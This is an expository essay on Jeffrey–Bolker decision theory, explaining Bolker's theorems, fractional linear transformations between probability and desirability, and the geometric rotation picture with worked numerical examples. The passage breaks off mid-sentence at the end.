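# Fractional linear transformations and the trade-off between probability and desirability in Jeffrey–Bolker decision theory

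## Preferences over propositions

Jeffrey–Bolker decision theory is an account of rational belief and desire that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. It starts with an agent's ranking of propositions by how welcome each would be as news. One can derive a probability and a desirability for every proposition from this ranking alone. The probability measures how strongly the agent believes the proposition, and the desirability measures how good the news would be. But the ranking usually fits more than one set of probabilities and desirabilities, and these sets can differ on which of two propositions is more likely.

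Two colleagues, Ana and Ben, are waiting to hear about a grant. They may get all of the money, part of it, or none. Ana assigns a probability of 1/4 to a full award, 1/2 to a partial award, and 1/4 to a rejection. Ben is more hopeful and assigns 3/8, 1/2, and 1/8. Yet given any two reports they could hear, such as "you got something" and "you didn't get the full amount", they would prefer the same one.

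They can agree because the difference in their desires exactly offsets the difference in their beliefs. For Ana, a rejection would be as bad as a full award would be good. Ben thinks a rejection is less likely than Ana does, but for him it would be three times as bad as a full award would be good. Someone who knew only their rankings couldn't tell which of them was more hopeful about the award.

Jeffrey set out the theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), which he completed at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in 1963–64 (James M. Joyce, *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*). Its mathematical foundation comes from Bolker's Harvard dissertation of April 1965 and his 1966 paper of the same title, *Functions resembling quotients of measures*, published in a mathematics journal. Bolker's *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967) restated the results for philosophers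 and interpreted them for Jeffrey's model. In the revised edition of Jeffrey's book (1983), the chapter on the foundations is titled "Existence: Bolker's Axioms", according to the publisher's contents list. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) still uses the framework, to model agents who are unsure of their own values and stop to refine them before they act.

### Propositions as news

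A proposition is anything that can be true or false. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) introduces the theory by picturing a proposition as the set of possibilities in which it is true. For example, "I have a refreshing swim with friends" is the set of all possible worlds in which that swim takes place. "Not A" is everything outside the set A, "A or B" is the two sets together, and "A and B" is their overlap. Two propositions exclude each other when they have no possibility in common. The proposition T is the set of all possibilities. The proposition F is the empty set. It cannot be true, and the preference ranking excludes it.

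Acts are also propositions. In Briggs's example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, an agent has both a desire about taking an umbrella to work and a degree of belief that she will take it. By contrast, Leonard Savage's theory, the standard one in economics, treats acts, states of the world and outcomes as separate kinds of things.

In this theory, to prefer A to B is to prefer, all things considered, learning that A is true to learning that B is true. Jeffrey therefore interprets desirability as news value, a measure of how pleased or disappointed the agent would be to learn that a proposition is true. T is not news, because she already knows it, and its desirability is 0 by convention. Good news then has positive desirability, bad news has negative desirability, and a proposition ranked equal to T is neutral.

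Much of the controversy around Jeffrey's book concerns the gap between ranking news and advising an agent what to do. Suppose you and a twin who thinks just as you do must each decide, separately, whether to be nice or nasty to the other. Learning that you are about to be nice would be good news, because your twin is probably about to do the same. But your being nice does not make her nice, and whatever she does, you gain by being nasty. Causal decision theorists, who hold that an agent should go by what her acts bring about, regard such cases as refuting Jeffrey's theory. In the 1983 edition, Jeffrey added the rule that one should choose for the person one expects to be once one has chosen, but he later gave this up as a solution. Broome's answer seems better for present purposes. He holds that the objection may well be cogent against a theory of decision but does not affect a theory of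 *valuation*, because it really would be better for you if you turned out to be nice.

### The desirability of "A or B"

Probability follows the usual rules, so each proposition A has a probability P(A) between 0 and 1, P(T) = 1, and P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B are mutually exclusive.

Desirability cannot add like that. Schwarz's open textbook, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, has a picnic that may take place in any of three parks, two of them equally convenient for you. The news that it will be in one or other of the convenient parks is not twice as good as the news that it will be in a particular one of them. It is exactly as good. And if you like one park better than the other, "one or the other" should fall somewhere in between, closer to whichever park you think the likelier. So desirability averages. For A and B that exclude each other,

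V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Dividing by P(A) + P(B) turns the weights into the conditional probabilities of A and of B *given that one of them is true*. Without this division, every improbable proposition would have a desirability near 0, even though we are not indifferent to things just because they are unlikely.

Ana's numbers give an example. Let her desirability for the full award be 30, for the partial award 0, and for no award −30. The news "full or partial" is then worth (¼ × 30 + ½ × 0) / ¾ = 10 to her. Ben's desirabilities are 20, 0 and −60, and for him the same news is worth (⅜ × 20 + ½ × 0) / ⅞, or about 8.6. Three possibilities make seven propositions, leaving out F, and the formula settles them all:

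| News | Ana: P | Ana: V | Ben: P | Ben: V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full award | 1/4 | 30 | 3/8 | 20 |
| Full or partial | 3/4 | 10 | 7/8 | 8.6 |
| Partial award | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Full or none | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| T (full, partial or none) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Partial or none | 3/4 | −10 | 5/8 | −12 |
| No award | 1/4 | −30 | 1/8 | −60 |

Both columns of desirabilities put the seven propositions in the same order, with the same ties. Many other numbers would also produce this order, but this case is interesting because the agreement can continue to hold however finely one divides the three possibilities by adding detail about the grant.

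The formula also makes desirability depend on belief. Broome's swimmer may or may not get cramp, so the desirability of the swim depends on how likely she thinks cramp is. If she gets cramp she may or may not drown, so the desirability of swimming with cramp depends on another probability. In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory this never stops, and no proposition is a final outcome whose value is independent of belief. We therefore cannot separate Ana's wants from her opinions by finding the things she wants for their own sake, because the theory contains no such things.

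### Probability times desirability

Averages are awkward to work with, and a simple device gets rid of them. Multiply each proposition's desirability by its probability and call the product Q:

Q(A) = P(A)V(A).

If A and B exclude each other, P(A or B) is the denominator of the averaging formula, so it cancels:

Q(A or B) = P(A or B) × V(A or B)
= P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B) = Q(A) + Q(B).

So Q adds, just as P does. Mathematicians call a quantity that adds in this way a measure (area is one, since the area of two separate plots is the sum of their areas), and Q is a *signed* measure because it can be negative. Desirability is then the ratio of the two:

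V(A) = Q(A)/P(A).

This explains the title of Bolker's 1966 paper. The function that puts propositions in order of preference is a quotient of measures.

Broome advises treating Q as only a convenient construction, and nobody has an obvious feeling that corresponds to it. Q still shows what Ana and her colleague Ben have in common. For Ana, Q is 7.5 for the full award, 0 for the partial award and −7.5 for none. Ben has different probabilities and desirabilities but the same products, with ⅜ × 20 = 7.5 for the full award and ⅛ × −60 = −7.5 for none.

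### Bolker's existence theorem

So far we have derived the ranking from the numbers. Bolker started with only a ranking and asked when numbers exist that would produce it.

The ranking has to be complete, so that the agent can compare any two propositions, and transitive, so that her preferences do not run in circles. Four further conditions are more substantive. Averaging requires that if A and B exclude each other, "A or B" ranks strictly between them when one is better, and level with both when they are level. For impartiality, suppose that A and B exclude each other and rank level. If "A or C" ranks level with "B or C" for some C that excludes both and does not rank level with them, then the same must hold for every other such C. Continuity rules out jumps in the ranking. If ever wider (or ever narrower) propositions close in on a limit that ranks strictly between two others, then from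 some point on they must rank between those two as well. Atomlessness concerns the stock of propositions and requires that each one except F split into narrower ones. One can always arrange this by adding how some coin would land if tossed. The stock must also be complete, which means that one can join any collection of its propositions, even an infinite one, with "or".

Bolker proved that when all this holds, there exist a probability P and a signed measure Q such that, for all propositions A and B other than F,

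the agent ranks A at least as high as B if and only if Q(A)/P(A) ≥ Q(B)/P(B).

Setting V = Q/P gives a desirability that obeys the averaging formula. Any such pair (P, V) is a *representation* of the agent's preferences. The theorem's proof is hard, and Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, know of no student-friendly introduction to it. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, calls the theorem the "gold standard" among results of its kind.

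Averaging seems hard to reject, at least for news, because a report that leaves open which of two things happened can hardly be better than both or worse than both. But it requires every proposition in the ranking to have positive probability. If B had probability zero, adding it to A would change nothing, so "A or B" would rank level with A even when B was worse, which averaging forbids. Bolker's defence was that the agent can leave propositions with probability zero out of the ranking. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a recent informal exposition, treats this as a merit, since nobody then has to rank things she is certain cannot happen.

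Impartiality is the odd axiom, but it makes sense as a test for equal probability. Suppose the partial award might come in spring or in autumn and Ana does not care which. The test compares "full, or partial in spring" with "full, or partial in autumn". If she thinks spring and autumn equally likely, a quarter each, both have desirability 7.5 / ½ = 15. If she gives spring three-eighths and autumn one-eighth, the desirabilities are 12 and 20, because the more likely season lowers the average more. The axiom requires the test to give the same result whatever one uses in place of the full award.

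That is a reasonable thing to want, but the explanation relies on probabilities and weighted averages, which were supposed to be derived from the axioms. Broome finds this unsatisfactory, though he notes that one of Savage's postulates has exactly the same problem. Jeffrey was blunter: "The axiom is there because we need it". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that any reasonable person will satisfy impartiality, because she would otherwise prefer whichever combination gave her the better chance of the good thing. Their argument also starts from an agent who already has probabilities and weighs prospects by them, so it may persuade someone who accepts that picture of the agent, but it does not really answer Broome's complaint.

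Besides knowing that suitable probabilities and desirabilities exist, we want to know how far the ranking determines them. In more familiar theories, such as Savage's or John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of lotteries, preferences fix utility up to the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degrees of different sizes, but if one day's rise in temperature is twice another's in Celsius, it is also twice the other's in Fahrenheit. Ana's and Ben's desirabilities are not related in this way. They share a zero, so a change of unit that took Ana's 30 to Ben's 20 would take her −30 to −20, but Ben's figure is −60. Bolker's companion theorem on uniqueness describes exactly how much more freedom the ranking leaves in both the probabilities and the desirabilities.

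## The transformation and why it changes no preference

Bolker's uniqueness theorem covers every pair of probabilities and desirabilities that fits a given ranking. Suppose that P and Q are one suitable pair of measures, with V = Q/P. Then another pair, P′ and Q′, represents the same preferences if and only if there are four numbers a, b, c and d such that

Q′ = aQ + bP
P′ = cQ + dP

and three conditions hold:

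1. ad − bc > 0.
2. P′(T) = 1, which means that cQ(T) + d = 1.
3. P′(A) > 0 for every proposition A except F, which means that cQ(A) + dP(A) > 0.

Broome states the theorem in this form. Each new measure is a linear combination of the two old ones, with the same coefficients for every proposition. The first equation is not very surprising. If c = 0 and d = 1, it amounts to V′ = aV + b, which is the change of zero and unit familiar from temperature scales. The second equation is strange because it makes the agent's new probabilities depend partly on Q, which reflects her desires.

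A few lines of algebra show that changes of this kind preserve the ranking. Showing that only these changes preserve it is harder, and the easiest way is to draw propositions as arrows in a plane.

*Probability Is Real and Value Is Complex*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives an example that helps to keep track of the algebra. A traveller comes to a fork in the road and does not know which of two possible worlds she is in. In the first world, the left path leads to a golden city, with desirability 1, and the right path leads to bandit badlands, with desirability −1. In the second, the left path leads to a nasty swamp (−0.5) and the right path to a fairly nice village (0.5). She thinks the two worlds are equally likely and that she is as likely to go left as right in either world, so each of the four destinations has probability 1/4.

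Suppose also that no further detail changes how desirable a destination is, so that reaching the city in the rain is exactly as good as reaching it in sunshine. Nothing is then better than the city or worse than the badlands, so all desirabilities lie between −1 and 1. The desirability of T is the average of the four destinations' desirabilities, which is 0.

### What the conditions prevent

If ad − bc were negative, the ranking would reverse. In the simplest case, a = −1, d = 1 and b = c = 0, so V′ = −V and the badlands rank highest. If ad − bc were zero, all propositions would be equally desirable. With a = c = 0.5 and b = d = 1, for example, Q′ and P′ are the same measure, so every proposition has desirability 1 and the traveller no longer prefers any destination to another.

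The second condition only ensures that the probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying all of them and Q by the same positive number leaves Q/P, and therefore the ranking, unchanged. The transformed probabilities in *Probability Is Real and Value Is Complex* don't add up to 1, but this is harmless because one can always rescale them and Q together.

The third condition rules out zero and negative probabilities. Without it, we could take a = 1, b = 0, c = 2 and d = 1, which satisfy the first two conditions. The traveller's new probabilities would then be 0.75 for the city, 0.5 for the village, 0 for the swamp and −0.25 for the badlands, which add up to 1. But the swamp would have no desirability, because calculating it would require dividing by 0. The badlands would have desirability −0.25/−0.25 = 1, against 1/3 for the city. The worst place would rank above the best one because its probability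 and its Q are both negative, so the minus signs cancel. A smaller c avoids these problems, and how small it has to be depends on how good and how bad the agent's prospects can get.

### Why the order survives

The new desirabilities must satisfy the averaging formula and rank propositions in the same order as the old ones. If A and B are mutually exclusive, P and Q are both additive over them, and so is any fixed linear combination of P and Q. P′ and Q′ are such combinations, so they are also measures, and their ratio obeys the averaging formula for the same reason that Q/P does.

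To find V′, divide the first equation by the second, and then divide top and bottom by P:

V′ = Q′/P′ = (aQ + bP)/(cQ + dP) = (aV + b)/(cV + d).

This is a fractional linear transformation, a fraction whose numerator and denominator are both linear in V. Converting a probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), is another example. Probabilities of 1/2, 3/4 and 9/10 become odds of 1, 3 and 9. The order stays the same, but the second gap is smaller than the first in probabilities and three times as large in odds.

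The proof that order always survives needs only school algebra. Write x for V(A) and y for V(B). Then A ranks above B in the new representation when

(ax + b)/(cx + d) > (ay + b)/(cy + d).

Both denominators are positive, by the third condition, so one can multiply through by them without turning the inequality round:

(ax + b)(cy + d) > (ay + b)(cx + d).

When multiplied out, both sides contain acxy and bd. Cancelling these leaves

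adx + bcy > ady + bcx,

which rearranges to

(ad − bc)(x − y) > 0.

Since ad − bc is positive, this is true exactly when x > y, that is, when A originally ranked above B. The same steps with equals signs show that ties are preserved. A and B can be any propositions, including acts and disjunctions ("A or B" propositions), so the two representations rank all propositions the same way.

The algebra also yields the size of the new gap between A and B:

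V′(A) − V′(B) = (ad − bc)(x − y) / [(cx + d)(cy + d)].

When c is 0, the denominator is the same for every pair of propositions, so every gap is multiplied by the same factor, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Otherwise, how much a gap changes depends on where it lies in the ranking. Jeffrey titled one section of *The Logic of Decision* "Perspective Transformations of Desirability", and perspective drawing does follow a formula of this kind. In a drawing of a straight railway track, the sleepers keep their order, but the equal spaces between them shrink towards the horizon.

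### The one-parameter form

The second condition fixes one of the four numbers once we know the others, which leaves three free choices. Two of these are the familiar choices of a zero and a unit for desirability, so Bolker's theorem allows exactly one more choice than the usual theories do.

The extra choice is easier to see with the zero out of the way. Broome keeps T at 0 in both representations, so that Q(T) and Q′(T) are both 0. Since P(T) = P′(T) = 1, putting T into the two equations gives

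0 = Q′(T) = aQ(T) + bP(T) = b,
1 = P′(T) = cQ(T) + dP(T) = d.

With b = 0 and d = 1, the first condition says only that a must be positive, and the transformation becomes

P′ = P + cQ = P(1 + cV),
V′ = aV/(1 + cV).

The number a sets the unit of desirability. If c = 0, then P′ = P and V′ = aV, so only the unit changes. Everything unfamiliar about the theorem comes from c. In notes for a 1998 symposium on *The Logic of Decision*, Bolker called the usual kind of result "classic uniqueness" and his own kind "weird".

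A transformation with a = 1 and c = 1/60 turns the probabilities and desirabilities of Ana into those of Ben, the two colleagues waiting to hear about a grant. For a full award, Ana's probability of 1/4 becomes ¼ × (1 + 30/60) = 3/8, and her desirability of 30 becomes 30/1.5 = 20. For a rejection, her probability of 1/4 becomes ¼ × (1 − 30/60) = 1/8, and her desirability of −30 becomes −30/0.5 = −60. Here c is small because their desirabilities run into the tens. The size of the change depends on the product cV, so if we measured Ana's desirabilities in units thirty times as large, we would need c = 1/2 for the same change.

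Theorists of measurement classify a scale by the changes that leave everything meaningful about it intact. Briggs's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with hardness and length. Mohs's scale of hardness records only which minerals scratch which others, so any numbers that keep the order will do. Lengths also have meaningful ratios, which are preserved by converting inches to centimetres but not by adding 7 to every length. Most expected utility theorists want utility to have a linear scale, as temperature does.

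Jeffrey's scale is looser than that, but much tighter than Mohs's. Cubing all the traveller's desirabilities would keep the propositions in the same order. But V³ is not a fractional linear function of V, so by Bolker's theorem no probabilities would make the cubes average correctly. Briggs also points out that Jeffrey's transformations act on probability and desirability as a pair. In the usual theories one can rescale utility without looking at the probabilities, whereas here P′ depends on V as well as P.

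### The traveller's new numbers

Let c = 0.5 and a = 1. The table lists the traveller's destinations from best to worst, along with the two paths and T.

| Proposition | P | V | Q | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.667 |
| Village | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.3125 | 0.4 |
| Left path (city or swamp) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5625 | 0.222 |
| T | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
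| Right path (village or badlands) | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.125 | 0.4375 | −0.286 |
| Swamp | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.125 | 0.1875 | −0.667 |
| Badlands | 0.25 | −1 | −0.25 | 0.125 | −2 |

The new probabilities of the four destinations are all positive, and 0.375 + 0.3125 + 0.1875 + 0.125 = 1. Both columns of desirabilities decrease from each row to the next, so they rank the destinations in the same order.

The paths are a better test than the destinations, because each path is a disjunction and its new desirability has to be the average of the new figures for its parts. For the left path, that average is

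(0.375 × 0.667 − 0.1875 × 0.667)/0.5625 = 0.125/0.5625 = 0.222,

and for the right path it is

(0.3125 × 0.4 − 0.125 × 2)/0.4375 = −0.125/0.4375 = −0.286.

Applying the formula for V′ directly to the paths' old desirabilities of 0.25 and −0.25 gives the same two numbers, 0.25/1.125 and −0.25/0.875. The traveller would still rather learn that she is going left.

The city used to be better than the village by 0.5, and the swamp was better than the badlands by the same amount. Now the first gap is 0.267 and the second is 1.333, five times as large.

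### How belief and desire offset each other

With a = 1, the transformation multiplies the probability of each proposition by 1 + cV and divides its desirability by the same number, so their product, Q, does not change. When c is positive, this number is greater than 1 for good news and less than 1 for bad news, so good news becomes more probable while its desirability shrinks towards 0, and bad news becomes less probable while its badness grows. The traveller's city becomes one and a half times as likely but two-thirds as desirable, and the badlands become half as likely and twice as bad. For a neutral proposition the number is 1, so its probability and desirability stay the same.

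Changing only the probabilities or only the desirabilities would alter the traveller's preferences. At the start, she is indifferent between the two worlds, because the good and bad destinations in each balance and both worlds have desirability 0. If she adopted the new probabilities but kept her old desirabilities, the first world would have desirability (0.375 × 1 − 0.125 × 1)/0.5 = 0.5 and the second (0.3125 × 0.5 − 0.1875 × 0.5)/0.5 = 0.125. She would prefer the first world, because she had become more confident of reaching the city there. If she kept her old probabilities but adopted the new desirabilities, the first world would have desirability (0.667 − 2)/2 = −0.667 and the second (0.4 − 0.667)/2 = −0.133, so she would prefer the second, to be safe from the badlands. When she makes both changes, each world has desirability exactly 0 and she is indifferent again.

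A negative c has the opposite effect. With c = −0.5, the city's probability falls to 0.125 and its desirability rises to 2. The badlands' probability rises to 0.375 and their desirability to −0.667. The village and the swamp have probabilities of 0.1875 and 0.3125, and desirabilities of 0.667 and −0.4. This traveller is more pessimistic about where she will end up, but she finds every place more desirable and still ranks them in the same order.

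A reader commenting under *Probability Is Real and Value Is Complex* interprets the case c = −1, which is allowed when every desirability is below 1. Call V the goodness of a proposition and 1 − V its badness. Then V′ = V/(1 − V) is the ratio of goodness to badness, and it ranks propositions in the same order as goodness does. The new probability, P(1 − V), is the old one multiplied by badness, so "our agent regards badder things as more likely".

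The same comment mentions another way to write the transformation, and it seems to me the easiest one for calculation. If a = 1 and V is not 0, turning the formula for V′ upside down gives

1/V′ = (1 + cV)/V = 1/V + c.

So the transformation adds c to the reciprocal of every desirability. With c = 0.5, the village's desirability of 0.5 has reciprocal 2, which becomes 2.5, so its new desirability is 1/2.5 = 0.4. The badlands' desirability of −1 has reciprocal −1, which becomes −0.5, so its new desirability is 1/(−0.5) = −2.

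Applying the transformation with c₁ and then c₂ is therefore equivalent to applying it once with c₁ + c₂, and a transformation with −c undoes one with c. For example, c = 1/60 turns Ana's numbers into Ben's, and c = −1/60 turns them back. So no representation is the original. The traveller's preferences do not single out equal probabilities over 0.375, 0.3125, 0.1875 and 0.125. If the equal probabilities look more natural, that is only because the example began with them.

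### Fixing the unit as well as the zero

Fixing both the zero and the unit of desirability does not remove the extra freedom, although it would be enough for a temperature scale.

Joyce states Bolker's theorem in a way that shows why the same approach fails here. In the notation used above, his equations are

P′ = P(1 + cV),
V′ = V(1 + c)/(1 + cV).

This is the one-parameter transformation with a = 1 + c. The extra factor keeps desirability 1 fixed, because 1 × (1 + c)/(1 + c) = 1, and T stays at 0 as before. Joyce also requires 1 + cV to be "uniformly positive", meaning it stays above some fixed number greater than 0. This is slightly stricter than Broome's condition, but the difference matters only if desirabilities approach a limit they never reach.

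With the unit fixed this way, the city is worth 1 to the traveller in every representation. With c = 0.5, her new probabilities are the same as in the table, but her desirabilities are now 1 for the city, 0.6 for the village, −1 for the swamp and −3 for the badlands. So the two fixed points do not determine the rest of the scale. The badlands can be worth −1 or −3 without changing her ranking.

One more number would be enough to determine c. If we learned that the traveller's probability for reaching the city was 0.375, we could start from the equal probabilities, solve 0.25 × (1 + c) = 0.375 to get c = 0.5, and then work out all her other probabilities and desirabilities. The probability of any other non-neutral proposition would do just as well. But we could not learn this number from her ranking, which is the same for every permitted value of c.

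## Events as vectors in a plane

A drawing makes the number c easier to understand. We can draw each proposition A as an arrow from the origin to the point (P(A), Q(A)), where P is probability and Q is probability times desirability. The arrow's slope, Q/P, is the proposition's desirability, so arrows slope upwards for good news and downwards for bad news. With V(T) = 0, T is a flat arrow ending at (1, 0), and F is the origin, which has no slope.

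For the traveller at the fork, the arrow for the city ends at (0.25, 0.25), the village's at (0.25, 0.125), the swamp's at (0.25, −0.125) and the badlands' at (0.25, −0.25). P and Q both add over propositions that exclude each other, so if A and B do, the arrow for "A or B" ends where B's arrow would end if it started from the tip of A's. The city and the swamp together make the left path, whose arrow ends at (0.5, 0.125) and has slope 0.25. This illustrates the averaging rule, since the slope of the combined arrow lies between the slopes of the original two, closer to that of the arrow that extends further horizontally.

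When every proposition splits into narrower ones, each of these has its own arrow. For example, half of the city's possibilities, such as those in which some fair coin lands heads, make an arrow half as long as the city's in the same direction. Broome cites a theorem of the mathematician Liapounoff, which implies that the tips of all the arrows then fill a convex region, one without holes or dents. The traveller's region is an octagon that runs from the origin to (1, 0), and its highest point is (0.5, 0.375), for "city or village".

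### Changes that keep the order of slopes

Bolker's equations P′ = cQ + dP and Q′ = aQ + bP move every point of the paper according to one rule. The familiar changes of scale and the unfamiliar ones are all special cases:

| Change | New position of (P, Q) | New slope |
|---|---|---|
| New unit of desirability | (P, aQ) | aV |
| New zero of desirability | (P, Q + bP) | V + b |
| New overall scale | (kP, kQ) | V |
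| Sideways shear | (P + cQ, Q) | V/(1 + cV) |
| Rotation by an angle θ | (P cos θ − Q sin θ, P sin θ + Q cos θ) | (V + tan θ)/(1 − V tan θ) |

Here a and k are positive, and θ is positive for an anticlockwise turn. A shear keeps each point at the same height and slides it sideways by an amount proportional to that height, like a pack of cards when one pushes the top sideways. The step from Ana's numbers to Ben's is a shear that slides the arrow for the full award to the right and the arrow for rejection to the left.

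To see why none of these changes disturbs the ranking, take the arrows for A and B as two sides of a parallelogram. Its area is

P(A)Q(B) − Q(A)P(B) = P(A)P(B) × [V(B) − V(A)],

if we count it as positive when B lies anticlockwise from A and negative when B lies clockwise from A. When both probabilities are positive, the area is therefore positive exactly when B is the better news. A linear change of the paper multiplies all such areas by the same number, the determinant, which here is ad − bc. The determinants in the table are a for a new unit, k² for a new scale and 1 for the others. So Bolker's condition that ad − bc be positive means that the change does not turn the paper over. Anticlockwise remains anticlockwise, and as long as every arrow keeps a positive width, the better of two propositions still has the steeper slope.

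Rotations and the first three changes in the table are enough to produce every permitted transformation. Up to a scale factor, the new probability dP + cQ measures how far a point lies in the direction of (d, c). Rotating the paper until that direction is horizontal therefore makes the widths correct up to scale. A new scale, a new unit and a new zero then complete the transformation.

### A rotation as a value of c

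Let φ be the angle of an arrow above the horizontal, so that V = tan φ. A rotation by θ adds θ to this angle for every proposition. The arrow for T moves from (1, 0) to (cos θ, sin θ), so T no longer has probability 1. Dividing both coordinates of every arrow by cos θ corrects this:

P′ = (P cos θ − Q sin θ)/cos θ = P − Q tan θ = P(1 − V tan θ).

This is the formula P′ = P(1 + cV) with c = −tan θ. An anticlockwise turn makes good news less probable because its arrow, which already leans towards the vertical, tilts further that way. A clockwise turn does the opposite.

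Dividing by cos θ has no effect on the slopes, so T still has desirability tan θ. Subtracting tan θ from every desirability puts T back at 0, and the result is

V′ = (1 + tan²θ)V/(1 − V tan θ),

which is aV/(1 + cV) with a = 1 + c². The earlier example with c = 0.5 and a = 1 is therefore a clockwise turn of about 26.6°, up to the choice of zero and unit.

The LessWrong essay that introduced the traveller rotates her arrows anticlockwise by 30°, which makes c about −0.577. The last two columns below also include the rescaling and the step that returns T to 0.

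| Proposition | New angle | P | Q | V | P, rescaled | V, with T at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 75° | 0.092 | 0.342 | 3.73 | 0.106 | 3.15 |
| Village | 56.6° | 0.154 | 0.233 | 1.51 | 0.178 | 0.94 |
| Left path | 44.0° | 0.371 | 0.358 | 0.97 | 0.428 | 0.39 |
| T | 30° | 0.866 | 0.500 | 0.58 | 1 | 0 |
| Right path | 16.0° | 0.496 | 0.142 | 0.29 | 0.572 | −0.29 |
| Swamp | 3.4° | 0.279 | 0.017 | 0.06 | 0.322 | −0.52 |
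| Badlands | −15° | 0.342 | −0.092 | −0.27 | 0.394 | −0.85 |

After the turn even the swamp has positive desirability, but it is still not good news, because T has risen to 0.58 and the swamp is still worse than T. The real change is in the difference in desirability between the two paths, which grows from 2 to 4 in the first world and from 1 to about 1.45 in the second. The essay gives 0.9 for this last figure, but that is an arithmetical slip, since it lists the desirabilities of the village and the swamp as 1.5 and 0.06.

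The drawing also shows why Jeffrey spoke of perspective. Each arrow, when extended, meets the vertical line one unit to the right of the origin at a height equal to the proposition's desirability. When the arrows turn and the line stays fixed, these meeting points slide along it by unequal amounts, so their spacing changes like that of the marks on a ruler seen at an angle.

### Turning too far

The arrow for the traveller's city lies at 45° and the arrow for her badlands at −45°. Turning them by 45° in either direction would make one of them vertical, and since tan 45° = 1, c must lie strictly between −1 and 1.

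Suppose she turns everything anticlockwise by 60°. The city's arrow passes the vertical, to 105°, and ends at (−0.092, 0.342). Its probability is now negative and its slope is −3.73, lower than any other destination's. Ranking the places by slope would put the city last, although its arrow is still the furthest anticlockwise. This ranking is wrong because one of the two widths is negative, so the sign of the parallelogram's area, which is still right, no longer agrees with the difference in slope.

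Ranking by direction would therefore survive a turn that ranking by slope does not. It requires only that all the arrows lie on one side of some line through the origin, so that the ranking cannot go round in a circle. But the widths can be probabilities only if the arrows stay to the right of the vertical. The best news limits how far the arrows can turn anticlockwise, and the worst news limits how far they can turn clockwise. If desirability is unbounded above and below, the arrows come arbitrarily close to the vertical at both ends, and no turn is possible.

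### How the rotation got its name

Vladimir Nesov introduced this picture to LessWrong in 2009. He took a finite set of outcomes, made every utility positive and scaled the utilities so that Q summed to 1. This makes Q a second probability distribution, which he called "shouldness". With P and Q as coordinates, the better of two events has the greater angle from the P-axis.

Nesov also pointed out that someone who has fixed P cannot get every ranking by adjusting Q. Suppose that A, B and C are mutually exclusive and equally probable. If A is better than B, then "A or C" must be better than "B or C", because the two combined events have the same P and the first has the larger Q. With unequal probabilities this can fail. Let the arrows for A, B and C be (0.1, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.4, 0). A has slope 2 and B has slope 1, but "A or C" has slope 0.4 and "B or C" has slope 0.56. A ranking therefore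 carries some information about probability, and Nesov concluded that a prior is part of an agent's preferences.

The same post then mixes the two distributions:

p′ = αp + (1 − β)q
q′ = βq + (1 − α)p.

It gives α > β, with the new values positive, as the condition for keeping the order. That cannot be right for these formulas, because their determinant is αβ − (1 − α)(1 − β) = α + β − 1, so the condition should be α + β > 1. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.2, for example, an event at (0.5, 0.5) moves to (0.6, 0.4), and a better one at (0.25, 0.5) moves to (0.5, 0.25). Their ratios q/p change from 1 and 2 to 0.67 and 0.5, so the order reverses even though α > β and all the values are positive. The stated condition would be correct for the formulas p′ = αp + (1 − α)q and q′ = βp + (1 − β)q, whose determinant is α − β, so this may just be a transcription error.

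Scott Garrabrant then proposed treating the pair (P, Q) as a single measure whose values are vectors. The choice of axes is then arbitrary, as it is on a map, and the preferences depend only on the vectors themselves. The essay with the traveller wrote up Garrabrant's version and introduced the name "Jeffrey-Bolker rotation". A shear would have worked equally well, since when V(T) = 0 the desirability scales produced by the two transformations differ only in zero and unit.

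If no axis is special, one must state that probabilities are positive without mentioning the horizontal axis. The essay requires a line through the origin with every arrow except F's on one side. Garrabrant preferred to require only that no proposition except F lie at the origin. The two conditions nearly coincide when the agent can split propositions with coins she does not care about, because arrows pointing all round the origin could then be shortened until they sum to zero, which would put a proposition other than F at the origin. The conditions differ over an arrow that points straight up, which would be a proposition with zero probability and infinite desirability. Garrabrant's condition permits infinitely good or infinitely bad propositions, but not both, since an upward arrow and a downward one could cancel. Bolker's axioms permit neither, because averaging excludes propositions with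 probability zero.

### The plane of measures and the positive cone

Broome uses a second drawing, which he takes from Bolker's 1966 paper. Here each arrow stands for a measure instead of a proposition. If we look only at the traveller's four destinations, a measure is a list of four numbers. In the order city, village, swamp, badlands, her two measures are

P = (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25),
Q = (0.25, 0.125, −0.125, −0.25).

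One can add such lists and multiply them by numbers, so each is a point in a four-dimensional space. With the full set of propositions, the space has infinitely many dimensions, but the combinations of P and Q still form only a plane. Every P′ and Q′ that Bolker's equations allow lies in this plane.

A probability also has to be positive for every proposition except F. The measures that meet this condition form a cone, because adding two of them, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another. The possible probabilities are therefore the measures in the overlap between the plane and the cone, scaled so that T gets 1. For the traveller, P + cQ is

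0.25 × (1 + c, 1 + c/2, 1 − c/2, 1 − c),

which is positive throughout when c is between −1 and 1. So the overlap is a wedge. One edge is P + Q = (0.5, 0.375, 0.125, 0), where the badlands have lost all their probability, and the other is P − Q = (0, 0.125, 0.375, 0.5), where the city has. The edges themselves do not count, but each ray between them gives a probability that fits her preferences.

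The rest of the plane has a use as well. For any level of desirability u, consider the measure uP − Q. Its value for a proposition A is

uP(A) − Q(A) = P(A) × [u − V(A)],

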